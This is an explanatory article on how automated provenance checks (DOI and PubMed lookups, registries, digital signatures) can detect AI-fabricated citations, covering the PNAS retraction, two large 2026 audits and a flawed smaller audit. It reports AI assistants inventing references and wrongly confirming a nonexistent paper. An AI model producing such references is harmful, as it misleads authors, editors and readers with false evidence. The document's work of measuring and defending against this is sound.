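# Machine-checkable provenance as a defence against AI-fabricated evidence

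## What a machine can check when an AI cites a source

AI systems cite journal articles, court decisions, web pages, photographs and test results to support what they write. Some of these sources do not exist, and others do not contain what the AI attributes to them. A person can find this out by opening the source and reading it, but that takes time, so publishers, courts and software developers have looked for checks that a computer can run alone. Most of these checks depend on provenance, a record of where an item came from and what people or programs have done to it since. For scholarly literature, the main tools are the persistent identifier, a permanent name for a work such as a DOI or a PubMed ID, and the registry, a searchable database that issues such names or lists known works. For photographs and other files, the main tool is the digital signature, a code made with a secret key.

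On 6 July 2026 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) retracted a commentary on lymphoid structures in the ageing brain, nine months after publishing it. *谁的锅* (李 and 梅, 2026), an article for a Chinese science outlet, describes the retraction notice. The journal's editors had noticed references they could not verify. The two authors admitted that they had used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to turn a list of PubMed IDs into formatted references, and had submitted the result without checking it. The commentary had between ten and twenty references, most of which match nothing in the public databases. The authors had also made a figure with generative AI, which the journal's rules forbid.

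The conversion did not need AI. A PubMed ID is a serial number that the US National Library of Medicine gives to each record in PubMed, its index of biomedical literature. Anyone can send the number to PubMed's public interface and get back the title, authors, journal and date, and reference-management software does this routinely. As long as the authors had copied their IDs correctly, a lookup would have returned the right works within seconds. 李 and 梅 also describe a wider audit, in which Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues found that about one in every 277 biomedical papers from early 2026 contained a fabricated reference, meaning one to a work that does not exist.

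### Why a model can invent a reference and a lookup cannot

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far, so that the probability of a whole reference is a product of such steps:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

When a famous paper's reference appears thousands of times in the training text, one continuation is far more likely than the others at each step, and the model reproduces the reference correctly. For an obscure or recent paper, no continuation stands out, but the model still produces a surname common in the field, a title in the field's usual style, and a journal that publishes such work. Each piece is likely given the pieces before it, but the full reference may not match any real paper. Starting from a PubMed ID is harder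 still, because the digits carry no information about the paper's content. A model without access to PubMed can get from the number to the title only if it has memorised the pair. 李 and 梅 do not report whether Copilot ran a search before it answered, but the output looks as if it was written from memory.

A lookup returns the database record stored under an identifier, or an error if there is none. It never composes a title, so it cannot fill a gap with something plausible. The result can still mislead, because a mistyped digit can return a real but wrong paper, and whoever filed the record may have made mistakes in it.

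Invented references are hard to spot by eye because they look plausible. Topaz, interviewed by 林 (2026) in *AI催生生物医学科研危机*, contrasted them with older citation errors, where an author gives a wrong page number or misreports a finding but the cited article is real. The AI-made ones are correctly formatted, carry the names of real and well-known researchers, fit the topic and have sensible dates. Many are chimeric references, which join parts of real works with invented details. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, found one under his own name. Google Scholar notified him that a paper in the *International Dental Journal* had cited him, Naddaf and Quill report in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*. He did not recognise the cited work, though its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021.

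Giving a model web search helps it check citations, but not reliably. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, the librarian Aaron Tay (2025) describes testing this with a nonexistent paper that had 43 citations in Google Scholar. The free version of ChatGPT identified the paper as real and linked to a page from another journal that only cited it. The paid version sometimes identified it as fake and sometimes did not. Newer models may do better on the same test, but the problem comes from the web itself, where searches find pages that cite works nobody wrote. Some papers citing Tay's example are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so people probably created the reference through careless copying, though Tay notes that these are poor-quality sources whose dates may be wrong.

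Tay also describes a design in which the model never handles bibliographic details. Every passage in the database has an identifier, which the search step passes to the model along with the text. The model writes its answer and puts only the identifier where a citation belongs. An ordinary program then confirms that the identifier is among those retrieved and exists in the database, and replaces it with the stored citation. Academic search tools can work this way because they search a bounded, curated collection, which a chatbot searching the open web lacks. In the PNAS case, the equivalent would have been to leave the PubMed IDs in the manuscript and let a script fill in the rest. Tay thinks the design nearly eliminates fabricated references, but it does nothing to stop a model from misreporting what a real source contains.

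### How a DOI works and what the registries hold

Seven weeks before the retracted commentary, PNAS published a research article on the same subject, *Dural ectopic lymphatic structures accumulate during aging* (Fruitman Davidi, Shirenova and colleagues, 2025). The article is about clusters of lymphatic tissue in the dura, the outer membrane around the brain. Its DOI (digital object identifier) is 10.1073/pnas.2425081122.

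The part before the slash is the prefix. The "10" marks the string as a DOI, and "1073" is the number that a registration agency assigned to the publisher. The part after the slash is the suffix, which the publisher can choose freely as long as it never reuses one. PNAS builds its suffixes from a manuscript number and a volume number, and 122 is the volume for 2025. A model that has processed many PNAS references can therefore get the prefix and the ending right, but it has to remember or guess the digits in between. *The Fluoroscopy Paradox*, a review of radiation exposure in spine surgery, discloses that drafting with the AI model Claude introduced mistakes in author lists, page ranges and DOI suffixes. After the journal's editors asked about the references, the authors corrected them against the original publications and the PubMed and DOI records.

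To register a DOI, the publisher sends a registration agency the DOI, the article's web address, and metadata that includes the title, authors, date, journal and often the reference list. When a reader clicks on a DOI, a central resolver looks up the address and redirects the browser to it. If the publisher moves its website, it updates the address and the DOI stays the same. If nobody has registered the DOI, the resolver returns an error. A program can skip the article page and request the metadata directly, which makes automatic checking easy. The agency does not read or judge the article, so a registry entry records what the publisher declared about the work.

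The largest DOI registration agency for scholarly articles is Crossref, a membership organisation of publishers. Crossref's *2026 public data file now available* (2026) announced a free download of nearly 180 million records, covering every DOI registered with it up to part of March 2026. The count keeps growing, and Crossref's *Metadata Retrieval* page gives a figure above 185 million. Anyone can query these records. Crossref's members, of whom there were more than 22,000 by its 2025 count, supply the metadata, and Crossref warns users of the file that the records vary in completeness and quality.

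DataCite is a second DOI agency, used mostly by repositories that hold datasets, software and other research outputs. Its members registered over 36 million DOIs in 2025, and DataCite (2026) reported that it held more than 100 million metadata records. A DOI from DataCite does not appear in Crossref's file, so a program that queries only Crossref will miss it.

PubMed indexes biomedical literature under its own serial numbers, and OpenAlex is an open catalogue that gathers records of scholarly works from Crossref and elsewhere. Neither issues DOIs. Topaz and colleagues used both for their audit. Their 2026 letter to *The Lancet*, *Fabricated citations*, puts PubMed at about 37 million records and OpenAlex at more than 250 million works.

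Google Scholar covers more than any of these, but some of its entries are much weaker evidence. When it finds a reference in a paper's bibliography and cannot locate the document, it may create a stub labelled "[CITATION]", with details inferred from the papers that cite the work. Stubs are useful for the many real works available only in print, but a fabricated reference also gets one once enough papers have copied it, which is how Tay's nonexistent paper came to have 43 citations. As far as Tay could establish, OpenAlex displays only references that it can match to a work it has indexed. A hit there, unlike a Google Scholar stub, means that someone deposited or located the work itself.

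### Five questions about one reference

Suppose an AI system cites the article by Fruitman Davidi and colleagues to support a claim about the brain. A careful reader would have five questions about the citation, each of which matters only if the answers to the earlier ones were satisfactory. The table shows how far a registry lookup settles each question, and how far a digital signature would if PNAS had signed the article file.

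| Question | Registry lookup | Publisher's digital signature |
|---|---|---|
| Does the item exist? (existence check) | Yes, if the DOI or title returns a record | Only for someone who already has the file |
| Is it the item described? (identity check) | Yes, by comparing title, authors and date | In part: it ties the file to the signer's key |
| Is it unchanged? (integrity check) | Only for changes the publisher reports | Yes, from the moment of signing |
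| Does it support the claim? (support check) | No | No |
| Is the claim true? | No | No |

Finding a record for a DOI is stronger evidence about whether a work exists than finding none. The DOI above returns a record, so the work exists. An empty result may mean that the work is fictitious, but it may also mean that the work never had a DOI, that another agency registered it, or that the citation contains a typing error. A program that treats every empty result as a fabrication will therefore flag genuine works. Automatic checks can also miss fabrications. Some journals now use them on references, but according to Tay their tools typically test only the formatting and whether the DOI resolves, so a nonexistent paper listed without a DOI passes.

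Identity needs a separate test because a reference can combine a real DOI with false details. For example, an AI might attach 10.1073/pnas.2425081122 to a 2023 article by "Okun et al." titled "Meningeal follicles drive memory loss". The DOI resolves, but the record gives a different title and the year 2025, and Eitan Okun is the last of fifteen authors. A program can make this comparison, but somebody has to decide how much disagreement to allow, because authors shorten titles, drop initials and cite the preprint's year instead of the journal's. Requiring an exact match will flag thousands of honest references, while loose matching will accept a chimeric reference as a sloppy citation of the real work it resembles. Tay describes this second error in citation indexes, where loose matching can credit a nonexistent paper's citations to a real one.

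Signatures were designed for the integrity check. The signer's software runs the file through a hash function, which reduces a file of any size to a short number called its fingerprint. Changing a single character produces an entirely different fingerprint. The software then computes the signature from the fingerprint and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify that the secret key signed this exact file. A reader who received the PDF from a chatbot or a stranger could confirm that it is the one PNAS signed. Crossref's record cannot be used for this check because it describes the article and does not normally contain the file's fingerprint.

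A digital signature identifies the key used to sign a file. Connecting that key to a journal such as PNAS requires a certificate from a body the reader trusts. Anyone who steals the key can sign anything with it. The signature guarantees the file's integrity only from the moment of signing, so it would still be valid if the authors had falsified a figure beforehand. Journals rarely sign their article files, so the integrity of most references goes untested. Makers of cameras and image software have gone further, with signed records under a standard called C2PA.

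Registries record the changes that publishers announce. MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* reports that an article retracted by *Breast Cancer Research* in May 2025 carried a clear warning both on the publisher's site and in PubMed. A program can read such a flag as easily as a title, but the flag appears only after somebody has found the fault. The PNAS commentary stood for nine months with a valid DOI and references to works that did not exist.

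Registry records can't show whether a source supports the claim it is cited for. Suppose an AI cites Fruitman Davidi and colleagues for the claim that dural lymphatic structures cause Alzheimer's disease. The paper's title makes a weaker claim, that the structures accumulate with age and show dysregulation in neurodegenerative diseases. Someone has to read the results to learn whether the researchers go further in the article. A signature doesn't settle the question either, because it would be equally valid on an article that contradicted the claim.

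The *PLOS One* editors' *Retraction* (2026) of a paper on producing a bacterial toxin in engineered *E. coli* lists 19 problem references. The editors could not retrieve eight of them, three appeared to have errors, and eight more appeared irrelevant to the passages that cited them. An existence check would have caught the unretrievable ones, and an identity check would probably have caught the three with errors, but the eight irrelevant references would have passed both. A single paper is little evidence of how common each fault is, but in this case a clean result from a registry would have been no reason to trust the rest of the reference list.

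A machine can help check whether a source supports a claim if it has the source's full text. In six rounds, two AI models checked the finished manuscript of *Prognosis Prediction in Adult Intensive Care*, a critical analysis of how doctors predict outcomes for intensive-care patients. They compared every factual and numerical claim with the full text of the sources cited for it, looking for substituted references and for statements that overstated or understated a study's findings. The authors then verified each suggested correction against the literature themselves and rejected some kinds of suggestion at their discretion. Unlike a lookup, such a check relies on the model's assessment, which can be wrong.

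A source can exist, match its citation, be unaltered and support the claim, yet the claim may still be false because the authors made a mistake. Tay makes the related point that retracted articles exist, and so do the products of paper mills, which are businesses that sell fake research papers. Either can have a DOI and accurate metadata.

### Errors, carelessness and forgery

False citations can come from a model's error, a careless user or a deliberate forger, and checks catch some of these more reliably than others. When a model invents a reference from memory, the invention is independent of what the registry contains, so an invented DOI will usually resolve to nothing or to an unrelated paper. Lookups catch this kind of error well because the reference was not adapted to pass them.

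A careless user is someone who had the means to catch the error and did not use them, or used the wrong ones. The PNAS authors are an example. Another is a researcher quoted in Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference*, who had asked ChatGPT to make sure the references contained no mistakes. The journal still published a fabricated one. Asking a chatbot to check a reference repeats the original weakness unless the chatbot consults a registry. The remedy is for the journal to run the lookup on every submission instead of relying on the author's diligence. This would help diligent authors too. Topaz told 林 that he once used a chatbot to polish a commentary and checked all the references because he knew the risk. The tool had still inserted an invented one, which the journal's editor questioned.

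Unlike a model that makes accidental errors, a forger can adapt to the checks. A forger who knows that a journal tests whether DOIs resolve can leave the DOI out or cite a real paper unrelated to the claim. With more effort, he can publish a fake work and obtain a genuine DOI for it. He can also sign a fabricated file with his own key, and the signature will verify. Public registries let him test references before submitting them. If a checker is public too, he can run a reference list through it, replace whatever it flags and submit only what passes. The checker might detect 95 per cent of models' errors and still detect none of that forger's references, so a success rate measured on accidental errors cannot be applied to deliberate ones.

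It is often hard to tell which of the three explains a given reference. Topaz said in the interview that the audit established that fabricated references were in the literature, but not who or what had put them there. He thought that AI tools, paper mills and weak review by journals had all contributed and had reinforced one another. 李 and 梅 describe a mixed case. In May 2026 the *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted a paper whose author had used generative AI to find sources and had not verified them, which sounds like carelessness. But the journal also reported evidence that someone had manipulated the peer review, and it declined to give details.

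Provenance still has some value against forgers because it leaves a trail. Someone must hold a DOI prefix, or deal with a publisher that does, to obtain a DOI for a fake article, and must hold a key to sign a file. An investigator who finds one false record can look up what else came from the same prefix or key, whereas an invented line in a reference list gives them much less to trace.

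## Two large audits of scientific references

In May 2026 two research groups published estimates of how many fabricated references the scientific literature contains, each starting from more than 100 million references. The figure of one affected paper in 277 comes from Topaz and colleagues, who looked up the identifiers attached to references in biomedical papers. A group led from Cornell University instead searched for titles in four collections that span many fields. Both groups found a steep rise from 2024. But for biomedical papers in late 2025, the Cornell-led estimate is more than 20 times as high as that of Topaz and colleagues. Most of the gap probably comes from references that the identifier check could not cover.

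### The Lancet audit

Topaz and colleagues used the open-access part of PubMed Central, the US National Library of Medicine's archive of full-text biomedical papers. Their program extracted 125.6 million references from about 2.5 million papers dated from 1 January 2023 to 18 February 2026. According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026), the program kept the 97.1 million references with a PubMed ID and left out the other 23 per cent.

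CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), a news report from an infectious-disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, describes the next steps. For each ID, the program retrieved the record from PubMed and Crossref and scored how closely it resembled the citation. When the record and the citation disagreed, filters that partly relied on AI removed probable false alarms, such as informally abbreviated titles. The program then searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The researchers recorded a title found in any of the four as a reference error, meaning a real work with the wrong identifier, and a title found in none of them as a fabricated reference.

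Suppose a paper cites an invented article, "Meningeal follicles drive memory loss", with the PubMed ID of a real study. The audit counts the reference as fabricated because the cited title doesn't match the study's title and appears in no database. Without a PubMed ID, the audit would have excluded the same reference at the start.

The researchers validated the method by checking 500 records and found a precision of 91 per cent. If that holds for the whole list, about 360 of the 4,046 references they identified as fabricated cite real works. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) notes that they did not estimate recall, the share of all fabrications that the method catches. Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, called the findings serious but said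 that the letter lacked considerable detail about its methods, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

The 4,046 references came from 2,810 papers. In 2023 about one paper in 2,828 contained at least one of them. By 2025 it was one in 458, and in the first seven weeks of 2026 one in 277. Some papers contain several, so the researchers also counted fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which rose from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026. The rate for review articles was 57 per cent higher than for other papers.

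Most affected papers (91 per cent) had only one or two fabricated references, which fits an author who accepted a few suggestions from a chatbot. But in a 2025 paper on surgery to reroute urine from the kidneys, 18 of the 30 references checked did not exist. All 18 fitted the paper's narrow subject and named real urologists. In another case, the same two people were core authors on 11 papers in one surgical journal, with 15 fabricated references on subjects as far apart as gene editing and gut bacteria. Topaz and colleagues considered that pattern consistent with a paper mill.

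### The Cornell-led audit

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four collections. Their audit did not need identifiers. arXiv holds preprints (papers posted before or without peer review), mostly in physics, mathematics and computer science. bioRxiv does the same for biology, and SSRN for social science, law and the humanities. The fourth was PubMed Central, from which they took a random tenth of the papers published between 2020 and 2025 and removed any preprints.

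*Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, by Zhao, Wang and colleagues, gives the matching rules. After dropping the 18.2 per cent of references that had no title, the program looked up each remaining title in a combined copy of OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, another open catalogue of papers. It retrieved the 20 most similar titles and accepted one if it differed by at most three characters, if the longer title began or ended with the shorter one, or if the differences came to at most a tenth of the two titles' combined length. These rules allow for typing errors, but they can also accept an invented title that only adds a subtitle to a real one. A reference with a real title but false authors or a false DOI also passes, because the program compared only titles.

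This step matched 95.1 per cent of references. The AI model GPT-4o-mini then removed references to non-academic sources and re-extracted titles that the software had parsed badly, leaving 1.54 per cent unmatched. A final search in Google Scholar found some of these.

What remained was a mixture of fabrications and real works that the databases lacked, and the researchers did not try to sort it reference by reference. In the years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the unmatched share had been fairly stable. They took that level as the normal rate of errors and gaps, and read the later excess as fabrication. In simplified notation, their regression is:

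U = α + εₜ + γᵥ + η

U is 1 if a reference has no match and 0 if it has one. The term γᵥ absorbs lasting differences between venues (journals, conferences and so on), α is a constant and η is noise. The quantity of interest is εₜ, the change in the probability of an unmatched reference between November 2022 and month t. Multiplying εₜ by the number of references in that month gives the estimated number of fabricated ones. The results for August 2025, the last month of data, were:

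| Collection | Excess unmatched references | Estimated number in the month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 fabricated references in the four collections for 2025. They projected the last four months from an exponential curve fitted to the earlier ones. Twelve months at the August level would come to about 153,000, so the projection does not change the order of magnitude. PubMed Central contributes nearly two thirds of the August count, and that part must have been scaled up from the one-tenth sample, which has only about 270,000 references a month.

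The method gives a rate but no list of offenders. If u₀ is the unmatched share before ChatGPT, the probability that a given unmatched reference is fabricated is

p = εₜ / (εₜ + u₀)

With an illustrative baseline of 0.1 per cent and an excess of 0.3 per cent, three in four unmatched references would be fabrications, but an editor would still have to find out which ones. To test the estimate, eight students searched the web by hand for 100 unmatched references from each collection. In all four collections, the predicted share of fabrications fell within the 95 per cent confidence interval of the students' results. With samples of 100, those intervals extend roughly ten percentage points either way.

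In this audit, too, the fabrications were spread thinly across many papers. In PubMed Central, the share of papers with at least half their references unmatched grew by only 0.018 percentage points, while the share with up to a tenth unmatched grew by 1.43 points. Rates were markedly higher in the least-cited tenth of journals and lower in the most-cited tenth, with no clear trend in between. All the references in the table had already passed a preprint server's moderation or a journal's peer review.

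Neither audit proves that AI wrote any particular reference, but the timing suggests AI was involved. Both groups found that fabricated references rose most sharply in mid-2024. Topaz and colleagues attribute the delay after ChatGPT's release to the 100 to 200 days journals take to publish a paper. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the rise on arXiv and bioRxiv began at about the same time, and preprints appear soon after submission. Zhao and colleagues suggest that newer AI search tools and research assistants, which add citations automatically, contributed. They also found more fabricated references in the arXiv subfields whose abstracts a detector scored as more AI-written (a correlation of 0.44), though such detectors make mistakes.

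Models still fabricate references when asked to provide them. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found that 35.3 per cent of responses from the five models released in 2026 were fabricated, and 31.8 per cent were correct in every field checked. Fabricated references are far less common in published papers, presumably because authors still find most of their references in other ways and catch some of the fabricated ones.

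### Why the biomedical figures differ

The Lancet figure of one paper in 277, or 0.36 per cent, is a share of papers, while the Cornell-led figure of 0.27 per cent for PubMed Central is a share of references, so the two can't be compared directly. A biomedical paper has about 51 references on average. At 0.27 per cent, 10,000 papers would contain almost 1,400 fabricated references, or about 1,100 if a fifth of the references lack a title or cite non-academic sources. Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. The periods are close enough to compare, and the Cornell-led rate is 20 to 30 times higher.

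The definitions explain some of the difference. Topaz and colleagues counted a reference as fabricated only if its identifier led to a different work and its title was missing from four databases, after filters designed to spare genuine references. Zhao and colleagues counted every unmatched title above the baseline, so their count would include any rise since 2022 that had another cause, such as more citations to poorly indexed journals. The students' manual check shows that this error could have shifted the estimate by a tenth or a fifth, but not by a factor of 20.

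That leaves the 23 per cent of references without a PubMed ID. In the Lancet audit, 10,000 papers had on average about 393,000 references with an ID and 115,000 without. If the Cornell-led rate is right and the Lancet audit caught every fabricated reference with an ID, the missing thousand or so would all be among the 115,000. About 1 per cent of the references without an ID would then be fabricated, against one in 7,700 of those with one, and about 95 per cent of all fabricated references would lack an ID.

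The way references get their IDs makes this plausible. A reader who commented on Retraction Watch's article pointed out that few journals ask authors for PubMed IDs. The publisher or PubMed Central probably adds most of them later, with software that looks for a matching record. An invented article has no record to match, so it should normally get an ID only if the software attaches the wrong paper's number or if the author or the AI supplied one. If so, the audit excluded most fabricated references in its first step and then counted only those that had an ID.

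The evidence from model errors is weaker. *MuninAI* (2026) cites a test by Rao and Callison-Burch, covering 931 papers, in which models consistently got the DOI wrong more often than any other part of a reference. Naddaf and Quill describe a study of literature reviews written by GPT-4o, in which 45 per cent of the references to real works contained errors, often in the DOI. But these findings concern wrong DOIs rather than missing ones, and neither concerns PubMed IDs. At most, they suggest that an invented reference will seldom lead a publisher's software to a valid record.

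Poor recall is the main rival explanation. If fabrications were equally common with and without an ID, the Lancet audit must have missed about 19 of every 20 fabrications it examined. That seems unlikely because its program compared each title directly with the record under the ID, though strict filters may have made it miss some. A title search on a few thousand of the excluded references would settle the question, but neither group reports one.

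A third count supports the higher estimate. Naddaf and Quill report an analysis by *Nature*'s news team and the company Grounded AI, whose tool looks for the closest match to each reference. They ran the tool on about 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers and checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. Of these, 65 cited at least one work that did not seem to exist, which amounts to 1.6 per cent of the whole sample. The Lancet audit's figure for the same year is 0.22 per cent. The *Nature* sample covers all subjects, not only biomedicine, but its figure is a minimum because nobody checked the remaining publications by hand.

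The Cornell-led figure is the better measure of how many fabrications there are in biomedicine, but the audit by Topaz and colleagues, which produced the lower figure, is still useful. It lists specific references that an editor can act on, nine in ten of them probably fabricated, and it shows a trend because it applied the same method to each year.

### What the registries leave out

Registries work best for recent journal articles in English. Scientists also cite books, theses, government reports, news stories and software, many of which have no DOI and no entry in an article index. In the Cornell-led audit, removing non-academic sources reduced the share of unmatched references from 4.9 to 2.33 per cent. The instructions to the AI model excluded theses, industry reports, datasets and software documentation, among others. This kept real items from looking like fabrications, but it also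 meant the audit could not measure how often theses or government reports were invented.

A PubMed ID is available only for work that PubMed indexes, so a biomedical paper that cites economics or engineering will have references without one. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* found 548 real works outside the biomedical literature by searching OpenAlex. Title matching does not work in fields that leave titles out of their references. Zhao and colleagues warn that their method may perform worse on small venues and on heavily mathematical papers.

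Differences in language are harder to correct for. Among the unmatched references in PubMed Central, Zhao and colleagues noticed real articles from non-English journals, some cited by their original titles and some in translation. A search for one version of a title will miss a record filed under the other. They therefore excluded every venue that appeared fewer than ten times before 2023, which also excludes any fabrication credited to a small or imaginary journal. Of the 100 publications that the *Nature* team checked by hand, 13 remained undecided, partly because they cited articles said to be in regional journals in other languages.

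Crossref has members in 165 countries and says it covers almost 90 per cent of the journals in the Directory of Open Access Journals, a vetted international list. This figure counts journals, not articles, and does not show which languages or regions the missing journals come from. However, one aim of the renewed partnership between Crossref and the directory is to give more support to journals in low- and middle-income countries.

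Only 421,698 of 738,379 SSRN papers with a DOI (57 per cent) had their references registered with Crossref. An outsider who relies on registry data cannot audit the references in the rest.

How much a failed search means depends on these gaps. Let f be the share of references that are fabricated, and m the share of genuine works that the registry lacks. If no fabrication has a record, the probability that an unfound reference is fabricated is

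f / (f + (1 − f) · m)

If f is 0.27 per cent, the Cornell-led rate for PubMed Central, and m is 0.1 per cent, the probability that an unmatched reference is fabricated is 73 per cent. It falls to 21 per cent if the registry lacks 1 per cent of genuine works, and below 3 per cent if it lacks 10 per cent. A failed search therefore justifies asking an author about a reference in an English-language cardiology paper, but it is almost worthless as evidence against a historian who cites Indonesian journals. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) compares five checking tools and lists database coverage among the causes of their errors.

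A checker can do better by asking whether the particular work should be in the registry. Grounded AI's tool treats a missing article as especially suspicious if scholarly databases index the journal it supposedly appeared in. The date also helps, because Crossref has operated only since 2000 and an older work has a DOI only if its publisher went back and registered it. A missing article from 1965 is therefore probably a gap in the registry. Invented references tend to have recent dates. In *GhostCite* (2026), a study of citations that models generated, 27.61 per cent of those dated 2000 were fabricated, compared with 98.75 per cent of those dated 2025. If a missing article is dated 2025 and its supposed journal is well indexed, it probably does not exist.

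### Fabrications that other papers have copied

The Cornell-led audit used Google Scholar to identify real works missing from the open catalogues. Its program accepted a reference if Google Scholar had the document itself, a bare "[CITATION]" stub with at least three citations, or at least three records with the exact title. The reasoning was that an invented title should appear in only one paper, while several papers will cite even an obscure real book.

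The nonexistent paper that Tay investigated has 43 citations, so it would easily pass the three-citation rule. *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (Digital Humanities Now, 2026) summarises how Ben Williamson, one of the paper's supposed authors, traced its continued citation as a real source. Under the rule, each of those citations would count as valid.

Such cases make the estimate too low, by an amount that depends on how often the same fabrication recurs. Models seldom invent the same reference twice. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* gave models 50 passages that had each led to a known published fabrication. The models mostly produced different fabrications, with an average title similarity of 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. *GhostCite* also found that invented citations recurred across repeated runs much less than real ones.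 Most fabrications should therefore stay below three mentions unless people, or AI tools that search the web, copy them from one paper to the next.

Copying appears to be increasing. Zhao and colleagues counted references that match no real publication but already appear in Google Scholar through other papers, and found a steep rise from 2024 in all four collections. This count includes titles with one or two mentions, which the rule would still reject. They also found the same trends with other thresholds, but they tried only looser ones, with a minimum of two citations or a wider tolerance for differences between titles. A stricter minimum, such as ten, would give a better idea of how many copied fabrications the rule accepts, but it would also reject more real but obscure works. The rule will also become less reliable over time, because fabrications with one mention in 2025 may have three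 by 2027.

### Outages

A lookup also needs a working registry. On 17 March 2026 a surge of traffic hit the Handle System, the servers behind the DOI resolver. According to Crossref's *DOI resolution and deposit outage on 17 March 2026* (2026), users could not resolve Crossref DOIs from about 06:30 UTC. The service was back by 09:30, but publishers could not reliably register new DOIs until 10:18. For up to three hours, a program that treated every DOI that failed to resolve as invented could have flagged thousands of genuine references. Programmers can avoid this by having the software flag a DOI only when it receives a reply that the DOI does not exist, and try again later when it receives no reply.

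That precaution would also have helped on 30 April 2025, when network problems at a data centre made both Crossref's DOI website and its lookup service unreachable, according to Crossref's *Networking Issues at our Data centre* (2025). It would not have helped from 29 April 2026 until early May, when the lookup service was running but had stopped adding new records, according to a Crossref incident report (2026). A program that looked up an article registered that week would have received an ordinary "not found".

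Anyone checking references in bulk can keep a local copy of the data instead of depending on a live service, as Zhao and colleagues did with OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. But a local copy goes out of date. Crossref's 2026 public file ends in March of that year, so a program using only that file would find no record of anything registered since.

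## The audit whose 939 missing references were all false alarms

The two large audits allowed for real works that are hard to find. A smaller audit made less allowance for them, and its first result was more than 100 times too high.

In *The 17% Gap*, İlter (2026) checked the references of 50 survey papers on large language models and generative AI published between September 2024 and January 2026. The paper's first version, from January 2026, reported that 939 of the 5,514 references (17.0 per cent) led to no identifiable work. İlter called them phantoms and warned that nearly one citation in five leads nowhere.

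In the revised version, İlter reports that none of the 939 missing references was fabricated. The revised audit found 13 fabricated references among the 9,012 it could check, a rate of 0.14 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 0.08 to 0.25). Nine of the 13 were chimeric. The new rate is lower than the 0.39 per cent that Zhao and colleagues estimated for arXiv in August 2025, but they measured a single month near the end of a steep rise and counted every unmatched title above their baseline.

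### How real references went missing

İlter's first program began by extracting the reference list from each PDF. A PDF mainly records where characters sit on the page, so software has to work out where each reference begins and which part of it is the title. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026), a paper on another citation checker, notes that even modern text recognition leaves small errors in author names, page numbers and identifiers, and that a column or page break can cut a reference in two.

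In İlter's sample, some references came out with the spaces between words missing. The program therefore divided the number of spaces in each reference by its total length. Ordinary English scores about 0.15 to 0.18, and the program set aside anything below 0.10 as "unknown". In all, 1,780 references ended up in that category. The filter could not detect other kinds of damage, such as a title run together with the authors and journal.

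The program also searched each reference for a DOI, using a pattern that accepts "10.", four to nine digits, a slash, and then a run of letters, digits and certain punctuation marks. The run stops at the first space, so the program may extract only the first part of a DOI that continues on a second line. In 29 references it extracted "10.48550/ar", the beginning of an arXiv DOI, and in four others it extracted part of a DOI from a computational linguistics archive. The resolver correctly returned an error for these fragments. The program counted them among 154 "broken links", and the abstract described all 154 as hallucinated identifiers. The pattern also accepts full stops, so one at the end of a reference can become part of the DOI unless the program strips it.

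Any reference whose DOI resolved scored 100 per cent, whatever its title and authors. A chimeric reference with a real DOI would therefore have passed at this step.

For references without a working identifier, the program searched Crossref and Semantic Scholar by title and compared the results by fuzzy matching, which accepts two texts as the same if they are similar enough. The usual measure is the Levenshtein distance *d*, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. The similarity in per cent is:

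similarity = 100 × (1 − d / length of the longer text)

İlter labelled a reference valid if it scored 85 per cent or more, "sloppy" from 50 to 85, and a phantom below 50. The table applies these rules to the PNAS article *Dural ectopic lymphatic structures accumulate during aging*, whose title has 58 characters.

| Text compared with the registered title | d | Longer text | Similarity | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
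| The same title with "ageing" for "aging" | 1 | 59 | 98.3% | Valid |
| An invented title with "decline" for "accumulate" | 7 | 58 | 87.9% | Valid |
| The correct title, with "Fruitman Davidi et al." before it and ". Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences 122" after it | 76 | 134 | 43.3% | Phantom |

The invented title reverses the finding but passes because most of its characters match the real title. The correct reference fails because the extraction software left other text attached to the title, and each extra character counts as an edit. It is unclear how many of İlter's phantoms arose in exactly this way, but 737 of the 939 scored between 25 and 50 per cent, with a mean of 36.8, which fits extra text around a real title better than a few typing errors.

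The first version already contained most of the evidence against its headline figure of 17 per cent. İlter described the 737 "syntax errors" as real papers whose text had been corrupted during extraction, but still counted them in that figure. Only 48 references, under 1 per cent of the total, scored so low that İlter classed them as pure hallucinations, and the revision cleared those as well. İlter also assumed that 30 per cent of the "unknown" references were invalid, which raised the estimate to 26.7 per cent and made 17 per cent look like a lower bound.

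The phantom rate hardly changed over the 16 months, rising by a statistically insignificant 0.07 percentage points a month. İlter took this as a sign that careless citation had reached an equilibrium, but software that fails equally often every month would also produce a steady rate. Running the program on surveys from 2021 would have distinguished the two explanations, because chatbots could not have caused a similar phantom rate in those surveys.

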